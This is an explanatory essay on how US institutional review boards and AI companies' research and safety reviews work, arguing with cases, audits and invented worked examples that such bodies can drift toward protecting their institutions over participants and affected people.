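# Whose Risks Review Boards Protect in AI Research

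## What review boards do and who bears the risks

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve most federally funded or federally regulated research on people in the United States before the research begins. Other countries have similar bodies, usually called research ethics committees. Their job is to protect participants ("human subjects" in US regulations), including people who don't know they are being studied. AI companies have more recently set up internal processes with a related purpose, some for vetting studies of their own users and others for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release.

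Critics of all these bodies argue that reviewers gradually start protecting the university or company that appointed them from lawsuits, sanctions and bad press, and put the people exposed to the research second. To judge that complaint, readers need to know what reviewers must check and whose risks the rules leave out.

### Origins of the US system

*Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, a staff report by the American Association of University Professors from around 2001, traces the concern behind the review board system to the Nuremberg Code, a set of standards for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. American cases did more to produce American law. In the Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama, which ran from 1932 to 1972, federal researchers watched the disease progress in hundreds of poor Black men and withheld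 treatment, even after penicillin became the standard cure. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with mental disabilities, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) quotes a passage from the American Medical Association's ethics journal that presents these two cases as the kind of abuse the regulations responded to.

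A press report exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, and in 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions applying for federal health research grants to set up review boards. The act also created a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out the ethical principles that federal officials must still respect when they decide what the rules cover. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote its regulations in 1981 and reissued them in 1991, when more than a dozen other agencies adopted the same text, which is why it is called the Common Rule (AmeriCorps, 2022). HHS revised the rule in 2017, and most of the new version has applied since January 2019.

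The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, pays for or otherwise regulates. But the AAUP reported that about three quarters of the largest research institutions had voluntarily extended review to all their research on people, whoever paid for it.

In its 2023 audit *Institutional Review Boards*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, counted about 2,300 boards run by some 1,800 organizations. Most are at universities. Others are independent, meaning that they belong to no institution that conducts or sponsors research. Independent boards reviewed 25 percent of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. Two federal agencies inspect boards to check whether they follow the regulations, but GAO found that neither had assessed how well review protects participants, partly because there is no validated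 way to measure it.

### Who sits on a board, and which studies reach it

*Protection of Human Subjects*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), currently requires a board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science and at least one mainly outside it. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution and no close relative affiliated with it. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can invite outside experts, who do not vote.

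Nothing in the text stops one person from filling both the lay seat and the outsider's seat, so four members of a five-member board can be employees. A meeting is valid if a majority of members attend, including a nonscientist, and the outsider can be absent. On the smallest legal board, three members can therefore hold a meeting and two of them can approve a study. The text doesn't reserve a seat for research participants. If a board regularly reviews research on children, prisoners or other people who are easy to pressure, the institution must consider appointing someone with experience of working with them, but doesn't have to appoint anyone. The board as a whole must also be able to judge research against "institutional commitments (including policies and resources)", so some of its members will know the institution's business well.

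Some studies face fewer requirements because research in eight categories is exempt from most of the rule. These categories include anonymous surveys, interviews whose disclosure could not reasonably be expected to damage anyone's legal position, finances, job, education or reputation, and short, harmless behavioral experiments on adults who have agreed to take part. Reusing existing data is also exempt if the data are public or the researcher records them without identities, which is one reason many AI studies never come before a board. The rule does not specify who decides whether a study qualifies. According to the AAUP, boards usually ask researchers for documents showing that it does.

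Expedited review is for minimal-risk studies that appear on a list HHS publishes, and for minor changes to studies already under way. A study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort researchers expect is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. The board's chair does the review or assigns it to one or more experienced members. These reviewers can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can reject one, at a convened meeting. The full board also meets to review every study that is neither exempt nor eligible for expedited review.

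The AAUP cites a study for the National Institutes of Health in which review boards rejected few proposals but approved fewer than 20 percent as submitted. Most of a board's influence therefore lies in the changes it asks for, and those changes are a better guide than rejections to whose risks the board is concerned about.

The review routes may soon change, because HHS has listed a revision of the Common Rule among its regulatory priorities. The revision would widen exemptions for some low-risk research and simplify the handling of trivial changes to a study's plan. HHS had not yet published a proposal when Gill wrote about it on September 20, 2026.

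### The approval criteria

Section 46.111 of the rule (in full, 45 CFR 46.111) contains the test that a study must pass. In plain words, the board has to find that:

- the researchers keep risks to participants as low as a sound study design allows, and where possible rely on procedures that participants would undergo anyway for their own care;
- the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, both to participants and in the form of important knowledge;
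- the choice of participants is fair, with particular attention to people who are open to coercion or undue influence;
- the researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or from someone with legal authority to give it;
- they will document that consent, unless the board has proper grounds to waive the requirement;
- where it makes sense, they will monitor the data as these come in, to keep participants safe;
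- where it makes sense, they will protect participants' privacy and keep the data confidential.

Studies of people who are easy to pressure need additional safeguards. A board can also waive the consent requirement. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, lists the main conditions: the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it.

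This list does not mention the institution, so its legal exposure, grants and reputation are not grounds for refusing or approving a study under 46.111.

Section 46.111(a)(2) also deliberately excludes some effects from a board's weighing of risks against benefits. The board should disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", and the rule gives effects on public policy as an example. The Food and Drug Administration's parallel rule for the research it regulates, which FindLaw reproduces, has the same exclusion in almost the same words.

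Suppose researchers pay 200 volunteers to record their voices, in order to train a model that estimates from speech whether a person is depressed. The board will ask whether the recordings could leak and whether questions about mood might distress the volunteers. If employers later use the model to screen out job applicants, the harm falls on people who were never in the study and comes from applying its findings, so the board should leave it out when weighing risks against benefits. But the board may still count better diagnosis of depression in the future as a benefit, because it does consider the importance of the knowledge the study could produce.

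There is a decent argument for this lopsided arrangement. The AAUP worried that boards might try to ban research that some people find offensive, and named work on abortion and on race and intelligence as at risk. If a few people could stop a study because of what society might do with its results, they could stop almost anything controversial. The exclusion takes that power away, but it also means the Common Rule requires nobody to weigh a study's wider effects. University officials may do so when they look again at an approved study.

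The rules mention people outside the study once, in requiring boards to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that arise during research and involve "risks to subjects or others". The criteria for approving a study do not cover risks to others.

### Vetoes, opinions and company reviews

Officials at a US institution may block a study that its IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that the IRB has not approved. A university that wants to stop a study for its own reasons can therefore do so openly through its officials, without relying on its IRB.

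Research ethics committees elsewhere do not all have this power. In the UK, a drug trial cannot lawfully start without a committee's favorable opinion, but much social science goes to university committees whose authority comes from university policy rather than a comparable statute. In Germany, the professional code requires doctors to consult an ethics committee before starting research not covered by the laws on drugs and medical devices, but the committee's advice is not legally binding. Ignoring that advice can still make research harder to publish or fund, because journals and funders commonly ask for evidence of ethical approval. A researcher who needs neither a journal nor a funder can go ahead.

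Company research review, one of two processes at AI companies that resemble ethics review, is how a company decides whether to approve studies of its users or papers by its researchers. The Common Rule usually doesn't cover work that a company pays for itself and that needs no federal agency's approval, so the reviewers tend to have only the powers the company gives them.

Safety review is an AI developer's internal process for deciding whether a model may be trained further, used internally or released. Most of the people it ought to protect have agreed to nothing and may never have used the product. A safety review deals mainly with the distant effects that an IRB should ignore.

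Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that ethics review with no power to block anything serves mainly as a signal to outsiders. They want binding vetoes over military uses of AI research, and they cite IRBs as proof that such vetoes can work. The legal contrast they draw is sound, but their formal model does little to support it because it assumes the result by treating enforcement as complete once a veto exists. A veto also gives reviewers the power to stop something without determining whose risks would lead them to use it, and they admit that hostile actors could capture it.

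### Who can be harmed

Participants face the risks that IRBs know best: injury, distress, exposure of private facts, and the lost job or lawsuit that can follow. Affected people are non-participants whom the research or the AI system may harm, such as a rejected job applicant or a man whose sister describes him to a researcher without asking him. Researchers may lose a year's work to a delayed approval or face an accusation they cannot rebut, and some spend their days reading violent material. Institutional risk is the risk that the institution will have to pay damages or will lose funding, licenses, revenue or reputation.

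A single decision can lower the risk to one of these parties and raise it for another. In testimony that AAUP reproduces, historians told a federal bioethics commission in 2000 that IRBs had instructed them to keep interviewees anonymous and either destroy their tapes afterwards or keep them in their private possession. Destroying the tapes lowers the risk to the university and to interviewees with secrets, because the recordings can no longer leak or end up in court. But an interviewee whom the historian misquotes can no longer use the tape to show the error, and a historian accused of inventing a quotation can't use it to show that the quotation is real.

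The testimony does not show that those boards meant to protect their universities. The AAUP has a different explanation, that boards carried over habits from medical research, where anonymity is normal. Either explanation could account for the order.

Drift toward liability is a gradual change in which a review body's decisions come to track institutional risk more closely than risk to participants and affected people. The definition concerns decisions, not motives. The change is gradual, so a single overcautious letter to a historian is not drift. Drift can also make a body less cautious, because institutional risk includes lost revenue. A body that follows institutional risk may approve a lucrative study with little scrutiny as readily as it blocks an embarrassing one.

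Protecting participants and protecting the institution often require the same precautions. A patient's death in a gene-transfer study at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999 led to renewed calls for stricter protection of participants. An institution that fears lawsuits or a suspension of its funding also has good reason to prevent such deaths, so a board that cared only about the institution would examine a dangerous protocol as closely as one that cared only about the patients. Careful review of dangerous experiments is therefore weak evidence of whose interests a board puts first.

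Whom a review board protects is clearest when the institution's interests differ from those of the people studied. A study of how a university treats its cleaners could embarrass the university while putting the cleaners at little risk, provided the researcher keeps their names confidential. An experiment that leaves a million app users slightly worse off without their knowledge may do the company no harm. A board that has drifted toward protecting its institution will be strict about the cleaner study and relaxed about the app experiment.

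## Why a board comes to protect its institution

A board can be strict about the cleaner study and relaxed about the app experiment even if none of its members is cynical. When federal inspectors visited Johns Hopkins University in July 2001, they found the chairs, members and staff of its review boards sincerely committed to protecting participants. The day after the visit ended, the inspectors' agency suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people because the boards had been doing their job badly. Sincere board members still notice what gets their employer into trouble. Regulators, courts, the press and paying clients can all make trouble for a board, and they do not always push it in the same direction.

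### Sanctions and the growth of compliance offices

An institution that takes federal money for research on people must give the government a written assurance that it will follow the Common Rule. If the regulator suspends that assurance, every federally supported study on people at the institution has to stop, including studies nobody has complained about.

Regulators began to use this power in earnest in the late 1990s. In May 1999 the Office for Protection from Research Risks, then part of the National Institutes of Health, halted research on people at Duke University Medical Center for four days. Within a year the office and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had stopped some or all clinical research at seven other centers, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). The Institute wrote that research administrators had not paid such close attention to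 their boards in two decades.

The office's successor, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), investigated Johns Hopkins after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in a study of how the airways relax. Researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a chemical that had no current FDA approval for use in people and had never been approved for inhalation. In its letter to the university, OHRP (2001) listed what the board had missed. Published work linked the chemical to lung damage, and a routine database search would have found it. The supplier had labeled the chemical for laboratory use only, but the consent form called it a "medication". An earlier participant had coughed and struggled for breath for eight days, and the researchers exposed other people before those symptoms cleared and before telling the board.

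Only seven of the letter's 31 numbered points concern Roche's study. Most of the others concern how the university's boards worked in general. Members did not discuss most new studies individually at a meeting, and the medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP had written to the university about several of its practices in October 2000, nine months earlier, but suspended research only after a death.

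PBS's *Research Halt* reported that $300 million in federal funding for clinical trials was at stake, spread over 2,400 experiments with 15,000 patients and volunteers. The interruption was short, because within four days OHRP had approved a plan to correct the deficiencies, according to PBS NewsHour's *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research* (2001). But administrators elsewhere had seen one badly reviewed study stop the work of colleagues who had nothing to do with it.

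In *Regulating Human Research*, the sociologist Babb describes what institutions did next, drawing on interviews with more than fifty people in and around review boards, most of them current or former administrators. Until the late 1990s a typical board consisted of faculty volunteers, usually with an unpaid chair and one clerk. By 2007 more than half the respondents to a survey of the field had offices with at least three full-time staff, and another survey that year put the median annual cost of running a board at an academic medical center at $781,224. The staff also took over many decisions, such as whether a study was exempt and what a researcher had to change before the board saw it. They were career administrators who ultimately reported to the university's leadership.

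Babb's account of audits gives a reason to doubt that the additional staff all went toward better protection for participants. OHRP had 22 employees to oversee more than ten thousand boards when she visited, so it usually audited a board only after hearing of a problem. Its auditors cannot set ethical precedents. They mainly check whether a board followed the required procedures and can document it, so good records help an institution whether or not the decision they record was wise. Because institutions knew the penalty could be enormous but were unsure exactly what compliance meant, they adopted the most conservative reading of the rules, a response that Babb calls "hypercompliance".

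The new offices grew quickly at universities with a lot of federally funded biomedical research and much less at liberal arts colleges, which had little funding to lose. This pattern doesn't settle whom the offices were protecting, because biomedical research is also where participants can die. The treatment of sociologists and other social researchers is better evidence. Just after the crackdown, institutions began to review these researchers' unfunded and exempt studies, although the rules for their work had not changed and interviewing people had not become more dangerous. Fear of sanctions explains that timing, while concern for participants does not. Administrators themselves later campaigned for a more flexible approach and won some social researchers relief, so a drift toward protecting the institution can be reversed.

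### Lawsuits

Jesse Gelsinger, the patient who died in the University of Pennsylvania's gene-transfer study, was 18 and had a rare metabolic disease. *Institutional Review Board Liability for Adverse Outcomes* (Onixt and Sterling, 2009) lists the failings that came to light afterward: the lead investigator stood to profit if the trial succeeded, researchers had not reported earlier adverse events, Gelsinger was not eligible to enroll, and the board had approved an inadequate consent form. His family sued the university but not the board. The university stopped using human participants in its genetic research, according to the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*.

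A court can also criticize a board that nobody has sued. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*, families sued an affiliate of Johns Hopkins over a study of how well different degrees of lead paint removal worked. The researchers had urged landlords to rent homes that contained lead dust to poor families with children, and then periodically tested the children's blood. The board approved a consent form that did not clearly explain that lead might build up in the children's blood. In August 2001 Maryland's highest court let the case go forward and found that researchers have a special relationship with participants that can create a legal duty of care. It rebuked the board for suggesting to the researchers "a way to miscast the characteristics of the study".

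That advice looks more like help for colleagues who wanted their study approved than an attempt to protect the institution, or at least a competent one. It left the institute worse off in court.

Suits against individual board members are rarer still. *The Suitability of IRB Liability*, a 2005 paper by the law professors Hoffman and Berg, identified only one in which the plaintiffs had sued members by name. Eighteen plaintiffs sued 22 defendants, including twelve board members, over a melanoma vaccine trial at the University of Oklahoma's health center in Tulsa. OHRP had confirmed several violations, including that the chair had approved changes to the study without a vote. A federal court dismissed the case in 2002 because the research regulations give injured participants no right to sue. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Alan Milstein, says in Relias Media's *IRB members face individual lawsuits*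 that the university settled the claims against the board members. The Tulsa board has since disbanded.

A participant who sues a board for negligence has to prove that the board owed a duty of care, that it fell short of the expected standard and that this caused an actual injury. Hoffman and Berg think each step is hard. Nobody has defined what a reasonable board does, and many trial participants are already so ill that they might have deteriorated anyway. Milstein told Relias Media that he names individual members in perhaps 10 to 20 percent of his research cases, those where oversight was plainly missing, and that he cannot sue a diligent member who made the wrong call.

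Fear of a lawsuit can still affect board members who would probably win. According to Milstein, an institution's standard insurance often doesn't cover them. John Isidor, who ran an independent board in Cincinnati, said that members named in a suit press the institution to settle, because they are prestigious and unhappy. One potential recruit also turned him down over liability, the only refusal the article reports.

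Babb thinks that lawsuits against boards are rare and that audits do more to shape what boards do. Her source for the claim that lawsuits are rare is Hoffman and Berg's article, which was fifteen years old when her book came out, so the claim is less secure than it sounds. She is probably still right about universities. But a company that does no federally funded research has no assurance to lose, so its reviewers have more reason to worry about lawsuits than about audits.

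### Unequal blame

Regulators, reporters and judges learned about the cases above because particular people had been hurt, and they then asked who had approved the studies. After Roche's death, the trade publisher Relias Media ran *Public says no such thing as too much regulation*. Nobody writes a similar story about a trial that a board blocked, because the patients it would have helped never learn that it was possible. The blocked researcher does know and can sue, but Hoffman and Berg expect such suits to be rare and hard to win.

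A board that weighed everything equally would approve a study whenever its expected benefit exceeded its expected harm. Suppose instead that members feel the full weight of any harm they approve but only a tenth of the benefit they prevent. They will then approve a study only if its expected benefit is at least ten times its expected harm. They will refuse every study in between, or delay it until the researcher gives up, and every member can sincerely believe that they are protecting participants.

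Blame also depends on how many people share the harm. If an experiment makes a million people slightly more anxious for a week, no user can tell that the experiment caused her anxiety, because she might have had a bad week anyway. Only a comparison with users outside the experiment would reveal the increase. Whoever ran the experiment has the data for that comparison but may prefer not to look, because knowing about a harm can create liability. A board that responds to blame will therefore be too strict about injuries that people can trace and too lenient about harm spread across many people.

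A dislike of risk may explain why some boards are strict, but their leniency about risks spread thinly across many people is harder to explain without concern about blame or money. Hyman, a law professor, traces the controversy over IRBs to differences in preferences, commitments to particular research methods and tolerance for risk. On that view, a strict board may just dislike risk more than researchers do. But a board that disliked risk in general would be strict about thinly spread risks as well.

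### Fees and the pull toward approval

Fear of blame makes a board cautious, but the institution's need for revenue encourages approval. Hoffman and Berg report that corporations fund 70 percent of the clinical trials of new drugs at academic institutions. A sponsor that dislikes the changes a university's board demands can move the trial to another university, so a board protects its institution's income by being easy to deal with. Board members also review the work of colleagues, some of whom may later have a say in their promotion.

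Independent boards feel this more directly because sponsors pay them for each review. Their share of investigational drug research nearly doubled between 2012 and 2021, and it had been rising for years before the pandemic. GAO put the share at 41 percent in 2020 and 48 percent in 2021, but that last increase may be partly an artifact. FDA officials pointed out that Covid restrictions had cut the number of trials that university and hospital boards reviewed, and investigators submit the underlying data voluntarily.

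The business has also become concentrated. GAO identified 31 organizations running independent boards in the April 2021 registry and estimated that 19 were still operating by the time of its review. Private equity firms had been buying boards and merging them. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92 percent of the drug research that went to independent boards in 2021, or roughly 44 percent of all the drug research in GAO's data.

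Babb gives the 2018 price list of the largest for-profit board, which charged $1,864 per study and $1,076 for each principal investigator. A trial with 50 investigators would have brought in $55,664 before fees for continuing review, extra consent forms and changes to the plan. Sponsors pay for the review whether or not it is favorable, so the pressure to approve comes from the hope of the next contract. Participants have the most at stake in a careful review but have no say in which board does it.

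Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that an emphasis on profit or speed had made boards owned by private equity less focused on harm to participants. GAO also heard praise for those boards' trained staff and ample resources. These are the opinions of a few people, and GAO had no measure of whether participants fared better or worse. Two independent boards said they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions said they took about 18. Faster review isn't necessarily less careful, because independent boards often meet at least weekly and can pay their members, while university boards rely on volunteers with other jobs.

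The most direct evidence of lax review comes from an undercover investigation that GAO reported in 2009. GAO sent three independent boards a plan for testing a medical device that did not exist, and one approved it. That board agreed to take on no new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are or whether university boards would have done better, but the closure shows that carelessness can ruin an independent board if someone catches it.

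The growth of independent boards is also connected to liability. Universities used to worry that regulators would hold them responsible if an outside board broke the rules. OHRP proposed in 2009 to hold the outside board accountable instead, and in 2010 it told Carolinas Medical Center that the board, not the hospital, would be responsible for the board's violations. Two experts and three boards told GAO that institutions could now send studies to outside boards without fear of liability. A university that does so reduces its own risk, but the participants' risk stays the same unless the outside board is better at its job.

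The Common Rule does little about this because its conflict-of-interest rule covers individual members and doesn't require a board to manage the conflicts of the organization it belongs to. Ten of the eleven boards GAO examined had procedures of their own, and five of the independent ones kept people from the business side off the board. Members don't always follow the rules that cover them, either. GAO cites a 2015 survey in which a quarter of academic board members with conflicts had voted on the related studies.

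### Two studies, two rankings

An example shows how an institution and its participants can disagree about which study is more dangerous. All the figures are invented.

In study A, a company tests a change to its chatbot on 10,000 users. Each user has a 1 percent chance of a week's distress, and the company has a 0.1 percent chance of facing a claim that costs it $1 million. In study B, 20 volunteers try a new drug. Each has a 0.5 percent chance of an injury that lasts two years. If anyone is injured, there is a 50 percent chance of a claim that costs $4 million.

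The expected harm in study A is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1 week, or 100 person-weeks. In study B it is 20 × 0.005 × 104 weeks, or about 10 person-weeks. The expected cost of claims in study A is 0.001 × $1 million, or $1,000. In study B the chance that at least one volunteer is injured is just under 10 percent, so the expected cost is about 0.1 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $200,000.

| | Study A (chatbot) | Study B (drug) |
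|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10,000 | 20 |
| Expected harm to participants | 100 person-weeks | about 10 person-weeks |
| Expected cost of claims | $1,000 | about $200,000 |
| Expected cost per person-week of harm | $10 | about $20,000 |

Participants in study A face about ten times as much total harm as those in study B, but study B costs the institution 200 times as much in expected claims. If a board divided ten hours of work between the two studies, study A would get three minutes in proportion to expected claims, or about nine hours in proportion to expected harm.

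The example counts a week of distress as equal to a week of injury. If a week of injury is more than about ten times as bad, the participants' ranking changes to match the institution's. The totals also don't show the risk to each person. A volunteer in the drug study would lose about half a week on average, and a chatbot user about a hundredth of a week. A board that cares only about participants therefore has a good reason to spend more than an hour on the drug study, but no such reason to spend only three minutes on the chatbot study. Only the neglect of the chatbot study is evidence of drift in this example.

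### Shore's case against ethics committees

The anthropologist Shore (2024) argues that university ethics committees confuse ethics with risk management when universities anxious about legal liability use review procedures designed for medicine, and that this tempts universities to use ethics review to mute dissent. He adds that the process reinforces itself, because once a committee approves a study, responsibility for its conduct shifts from the researcher to the committee, which then has a motive to control more of the research.

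Much of his evidence comes from his own applications. When he proposed to study the reform of New Zealand's universities, including the one he worked for, the application took up an entire committee meeting, and members worried that he might discover things outside the planned scope. A committee rejected another proposal, on industrial relations in universities, because it could not see how he would limit the focus of the research. It asked how he would make sure that he did not see things his proposal had not specified, a question that would suit a university that did not want to be studied.

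But Shore also describes applying to interview politicians, judges, military officers and senior officials about the role of the Crown in four countries. The committee asked how he would keep these people from feeling coerced, and suggested that the lead researcher should neither approach them directly nor know who had taken part. The university had nothing obvious to lose from that study, yet its committee was just as difficult. Habits carried over from medical research explain this case as well as the two that self-protection explains, and Shore himself gives the medical model more space than liability.

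Committees in Finland took less than 15 minutes to clear Shore's plan to interview university staff, after a check found no risk to the participants. Finnish universities presumably dislike embarrassment as much as others do. If so, the wish to avoid it is not enough to make a committee obstructive, and how a country sets up its review system also matters. Shore is one researcher describing his own disputes, so his account is better evidence of how self-protection could work than of how often it occurs.

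### Would more lawsuits help?

Fear of lawsuits may lead boards to protect their institutions, but Hoffman and Berg, who have both served on IRBs, argue against shielding boards from lawsuits. Participants don't choose the board that reviews their study, most boards earn nothing by being thorough, and federal agencies inspect few of them. A board therefore has little to lose by being careless unless an injured participant can sue. Hoffman and Berg also expect court cases to clarify what the rules require and to start a public debate about a review process that is closed to the public.

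If boards can be sued, volunteers may refuse to serve, and institutions may settle weak claims just to keep their members. Boards may become defensive, as doctors do when they order unnecessary tests. Members may also stop speaking frankly if a plaintiff's lawyer could read the record. Stalcup (2004), in *Reviewing the Review Boards*, argues that liability for boards makes poor business sense. She expected that injured participants would eventually sue boards regularly.

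Neither side has much evidence about boards themselves. Hoffman and Berg concede that there is only weak evidence that the threat of lawsuits deters misconduct of any kind. The more favorable studies they cite suggest that it reduces medical malpractice by less than 30 percent and negligent driving by about 10 percent. The evidence that lawsuits have made boards defensive is no stronger, and much of what looks like defensiveness in universities followed the federal suspensions.

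Their proposed compromise would require an injured participant to take a claim against a board to FDA or HHS first, much as US workers must take a discrimination complaint to a federal agency before going to court. If the case went further, board members would be immune from damages as long as they had followed all federal rules on reviewing studies and believed in good faith that their decision protected participants.

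The good-faith condition is the right test, because a member who approved a dangerous study to please a sponsor would lose the immunity. But it is hard to prove what members believed, and an Illinois court has already applied a state confidentiality law to an IRB and kept its documents from a plaintiff. The condition about following the rules is much easier to check, and it would give members a personal reason to care about paperwork, in addition to the institutional reason Babb describes. Claims about private research that neither agency regulates would go straight to court.

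Whether liability is a problem or a cure depends mostly on which harms courts will compensate. The law now favors people with a serious, traceable injury, so more lawsuits would probably make boards more careful with the drug study and do nothing for the chatbot users. Hoffman and Berg mention that this could change if courts treated seriously defective consent as an injury in itself. Several scholars favor this, and at least one court has accepted a similar claim, from a patient whose surgeon did not use the method he had promised. If each of the 10,000 chatbot users could recover $500 for taking part without proper consent, a successful claim would cost the company $5 million. Even a 1-in-20 chance of losing would add $250,000 to the chatbot study's expected cost, raising it above the drug study's. Reviewers who cared only about the company's money would then have to read the chatbot study's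 consent screen carefully.

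## Testing whose risks a board protects

Anyone with access to a board's files can check for drift in whose risks it protects. The applications describe what each study might have done and to whom, and the board's letters to researchers list the changes it required. They can first sort past studies by who could have been harmed, then sort the required changes by who benefited.

### Sorting past decisions

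Researchers testing a board should choose a sample of its applications before looking at how the cases turned out. They could take every fifth application from the past two years, as long as the sample includes both abandoned studies and studies declared exempt. Someone who took no part in the decisions then judges whether each study could expose participants to more than minimal risk, and whether approving it could cost the institution money or damage its reputation. This person shouldn't know what the board decided, because a study that took six months to approve can look dangerous in hindsight.

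The answers put each study in one of four groups:

| | Approval could hurt the institution | Approval could do the institution little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at risk | An early trial of a toxic drug | An experiment that leaves a million app users slightly worse off |
| Participants at little risk | A study of how the university treats its cleaners, with names kept confidential | An anonymous survey of reading habits |

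Most studies at a hospital are like the drug trial, and careful review of those reveals little about whose risks a board protects. Studies like the reading survey can't show this either, though they show how fussy a board is when nothing is at stake.

The remaining studies put only one side at risk. If a board is strict about the cleaners and lenient about the app users, that suggests it puts the institution first. A board that is strict about both may simply dislike risk, as Hyman suggests, or may be applying medical habits to everything, like the committee that worried about judges feeling coerced by Shore. A board that is lenient about both may not be reviewing much.

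Strictness has to have a countable measure, such as the number of changes to the study's design, rounds of revision or days until approval. Edits to wording shouldn't count.

Money makes the second question harder, because a hospital loses income when it turns away a drug company's trial. The sorter should therefore record what the institution would lose by refusing each study as well as what it might lose by approving it. If a board was lenient toward a study that endangered participants, could not embarrass the institution and brought in a lot of money, that would be about the clearest sign of drift in the files.

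One-sided studies are uncommon, and a hospital board may see only a handful a year. The sorter may have to go back several years to find twenty, which is still a small sample.

### Coding the conditions

Because boards reject so few studies, the second stage covers the conditions they attach to approvals. Coders classify each condition by asking who would be worse off if the board had left it out. In an invented example, a board attached 40 conditions to its last 15 approvals, and two people coded them separately before settling their disagreements.

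| Who gained from the condition | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody much (wording or records only) | 22 | Put the version number on every page of the consent form |
| The institution only | 8 | Show the findings to the communications office before publishing |
| Both | 6 | Encrypt the recordings |
| Participants only | 4 | Pay volunteers for completed visits even if they drop out |

This board helped the institution alone twice as often as it helped participants alone, but 8 conditions against 4 is a small sample. If each one-sided condition were equally likely to go either way, chance would produce a split at least that favorable to the institution about 19 percent of the time. With three times as many conditions in the same proportions, 24 against 12, the figure falls to about 3 percent. Real conditions cluster within studies, so even these percentages make the evidence look a little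 stronger than it is.

A bigger difficulty is that the 40 conditions are hard to interpret without knowing what problems the applications had. Suppose the 15 applications left 30 problems that could hurt participants and 15 that could hurt the institution, and each condition fixed one problem, except that the six conditions that helped both sides fixed one for each. The board would then have fixed 10 of the participants' 30 problems and 14 of the institution's 15, which would be strong evidence that it puts the institution first. But if the researchers had been careful and left only 11 problems that could hurt participants, the same conditions would have fixed 10 of the 11, and there would be little to criticize.

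The 22 wording conditions also need rechecking. In an example from UMass Medical School's *Topic Codes*, a guide to classifying what people say in board meetings, a speaker objects that participants will spend an extra 20 minutes under anesthesia and wants the researchers to be open about it. Requiring that disclosure would change only a form, but it would help participants. So would correcting the Johns Hopkins consent form that called an unapproved chemical a "medication". If five of the 22 conditions were like these, the participants-only count would rise from 4 to 9, above the institution's 8.

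A raw count of conditions also gives halving a dose the same weight as adding a telephone number, so coders should at least mark the conditions that changed what would happen to someone.

The grounds a board gives for a condition can help with the coding. BYU IRB's *Quick Guide for Reviews of Research Submissions* tells members of Brigham Young University's board to tie each request to the approval criteria, state regulations or university policy. The federal approval criteria leave out the institution's interests, so conditions based only on university policy are the first place to look for ones that help only the institution.

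Even a lopsided result from a large sample would not show drift unless the coders compared it with an earlier sample, say from ten years before. They also could not tell from the result why the board behaves as it does. The eight institution-only conditions might all come from a template that a lawyer wrote in 2009 and no member has thought about since. The people studied would be no better off, but a template is much easier to fix than a board's fear of its president.

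### What boards discuss

There is fairly good published evidence on what university and hospital boards discuss, little on why they discuss it, and almost none on whether participants end up safer.

The best evidence comes from recordings of board meetings. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, observed and recorded 20 meetings at 10 leading academic medical centers between November 2006 and July 2009, and transcribed the reviews of 104 studies. They read every application, noted which relevant Common Rule criteria it had not adequately addressed, and looked for those criteria in the transcript. Boards were therefore not penalized for failing to discuss something the application had already addressed adequately.

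| Criterion | Applications that left it inadequately addressed | Reviews in which the board never raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping risks low | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Weighing risks against benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Fair choice of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

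Informed consent was a different story. Boards discussed it in 102 of the 104 reviews (98 percent), and in 92 of the 104 (88 percent) they questioned it or asked for changes. Those two figures cover all the reviews, including any whose consent arrangements were already fine, so they aren't strictly comparable with the table. They do show that boards take up consent almost regardless of the study. (A later summary by Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues (2016), in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, reports that half the reviews did not compare risks and benefits. That is 52 out of all 104, where the 57 percent leaves out the 13 applications that had already done the comparison.)

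A board that was protecting its hospital well would insist on safety monitoring, since injuries can lead to lawsuits and suspensions. But the boards did not raise the problem in more than half of the applications with weak monitoring. This pattern is closer to the concern with paperwork that Babb found in the new compliance offices, though it also fits boards having no strategy at all.

The fairness figure is more suggestive. In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz said that some studies excluded a whole group, such as all vulnerable people, without explaining why, and that boards often didn't question it. Leaving children out of a trial protects the institution from the injuries it would be blamed for most. If children later take the drug without anyone knowing whether it works for them, they won't trace that to the board. The boards were far quicker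 to raise the protection of vulnerable people than the fairness of leaving them out, as we would expect if institutions are blamed more for injuring people than for excluding them. But the boards' forms could also explain the difference, because some boards had checklists about vulnerable groups and nobody went on to discuss the exclusions.

Lidz suggested a simpler explanation for how boards handle risks and benefits, which is that members assume research is good. That belief would make a board too lenient even if its members gave no thought to the institution.

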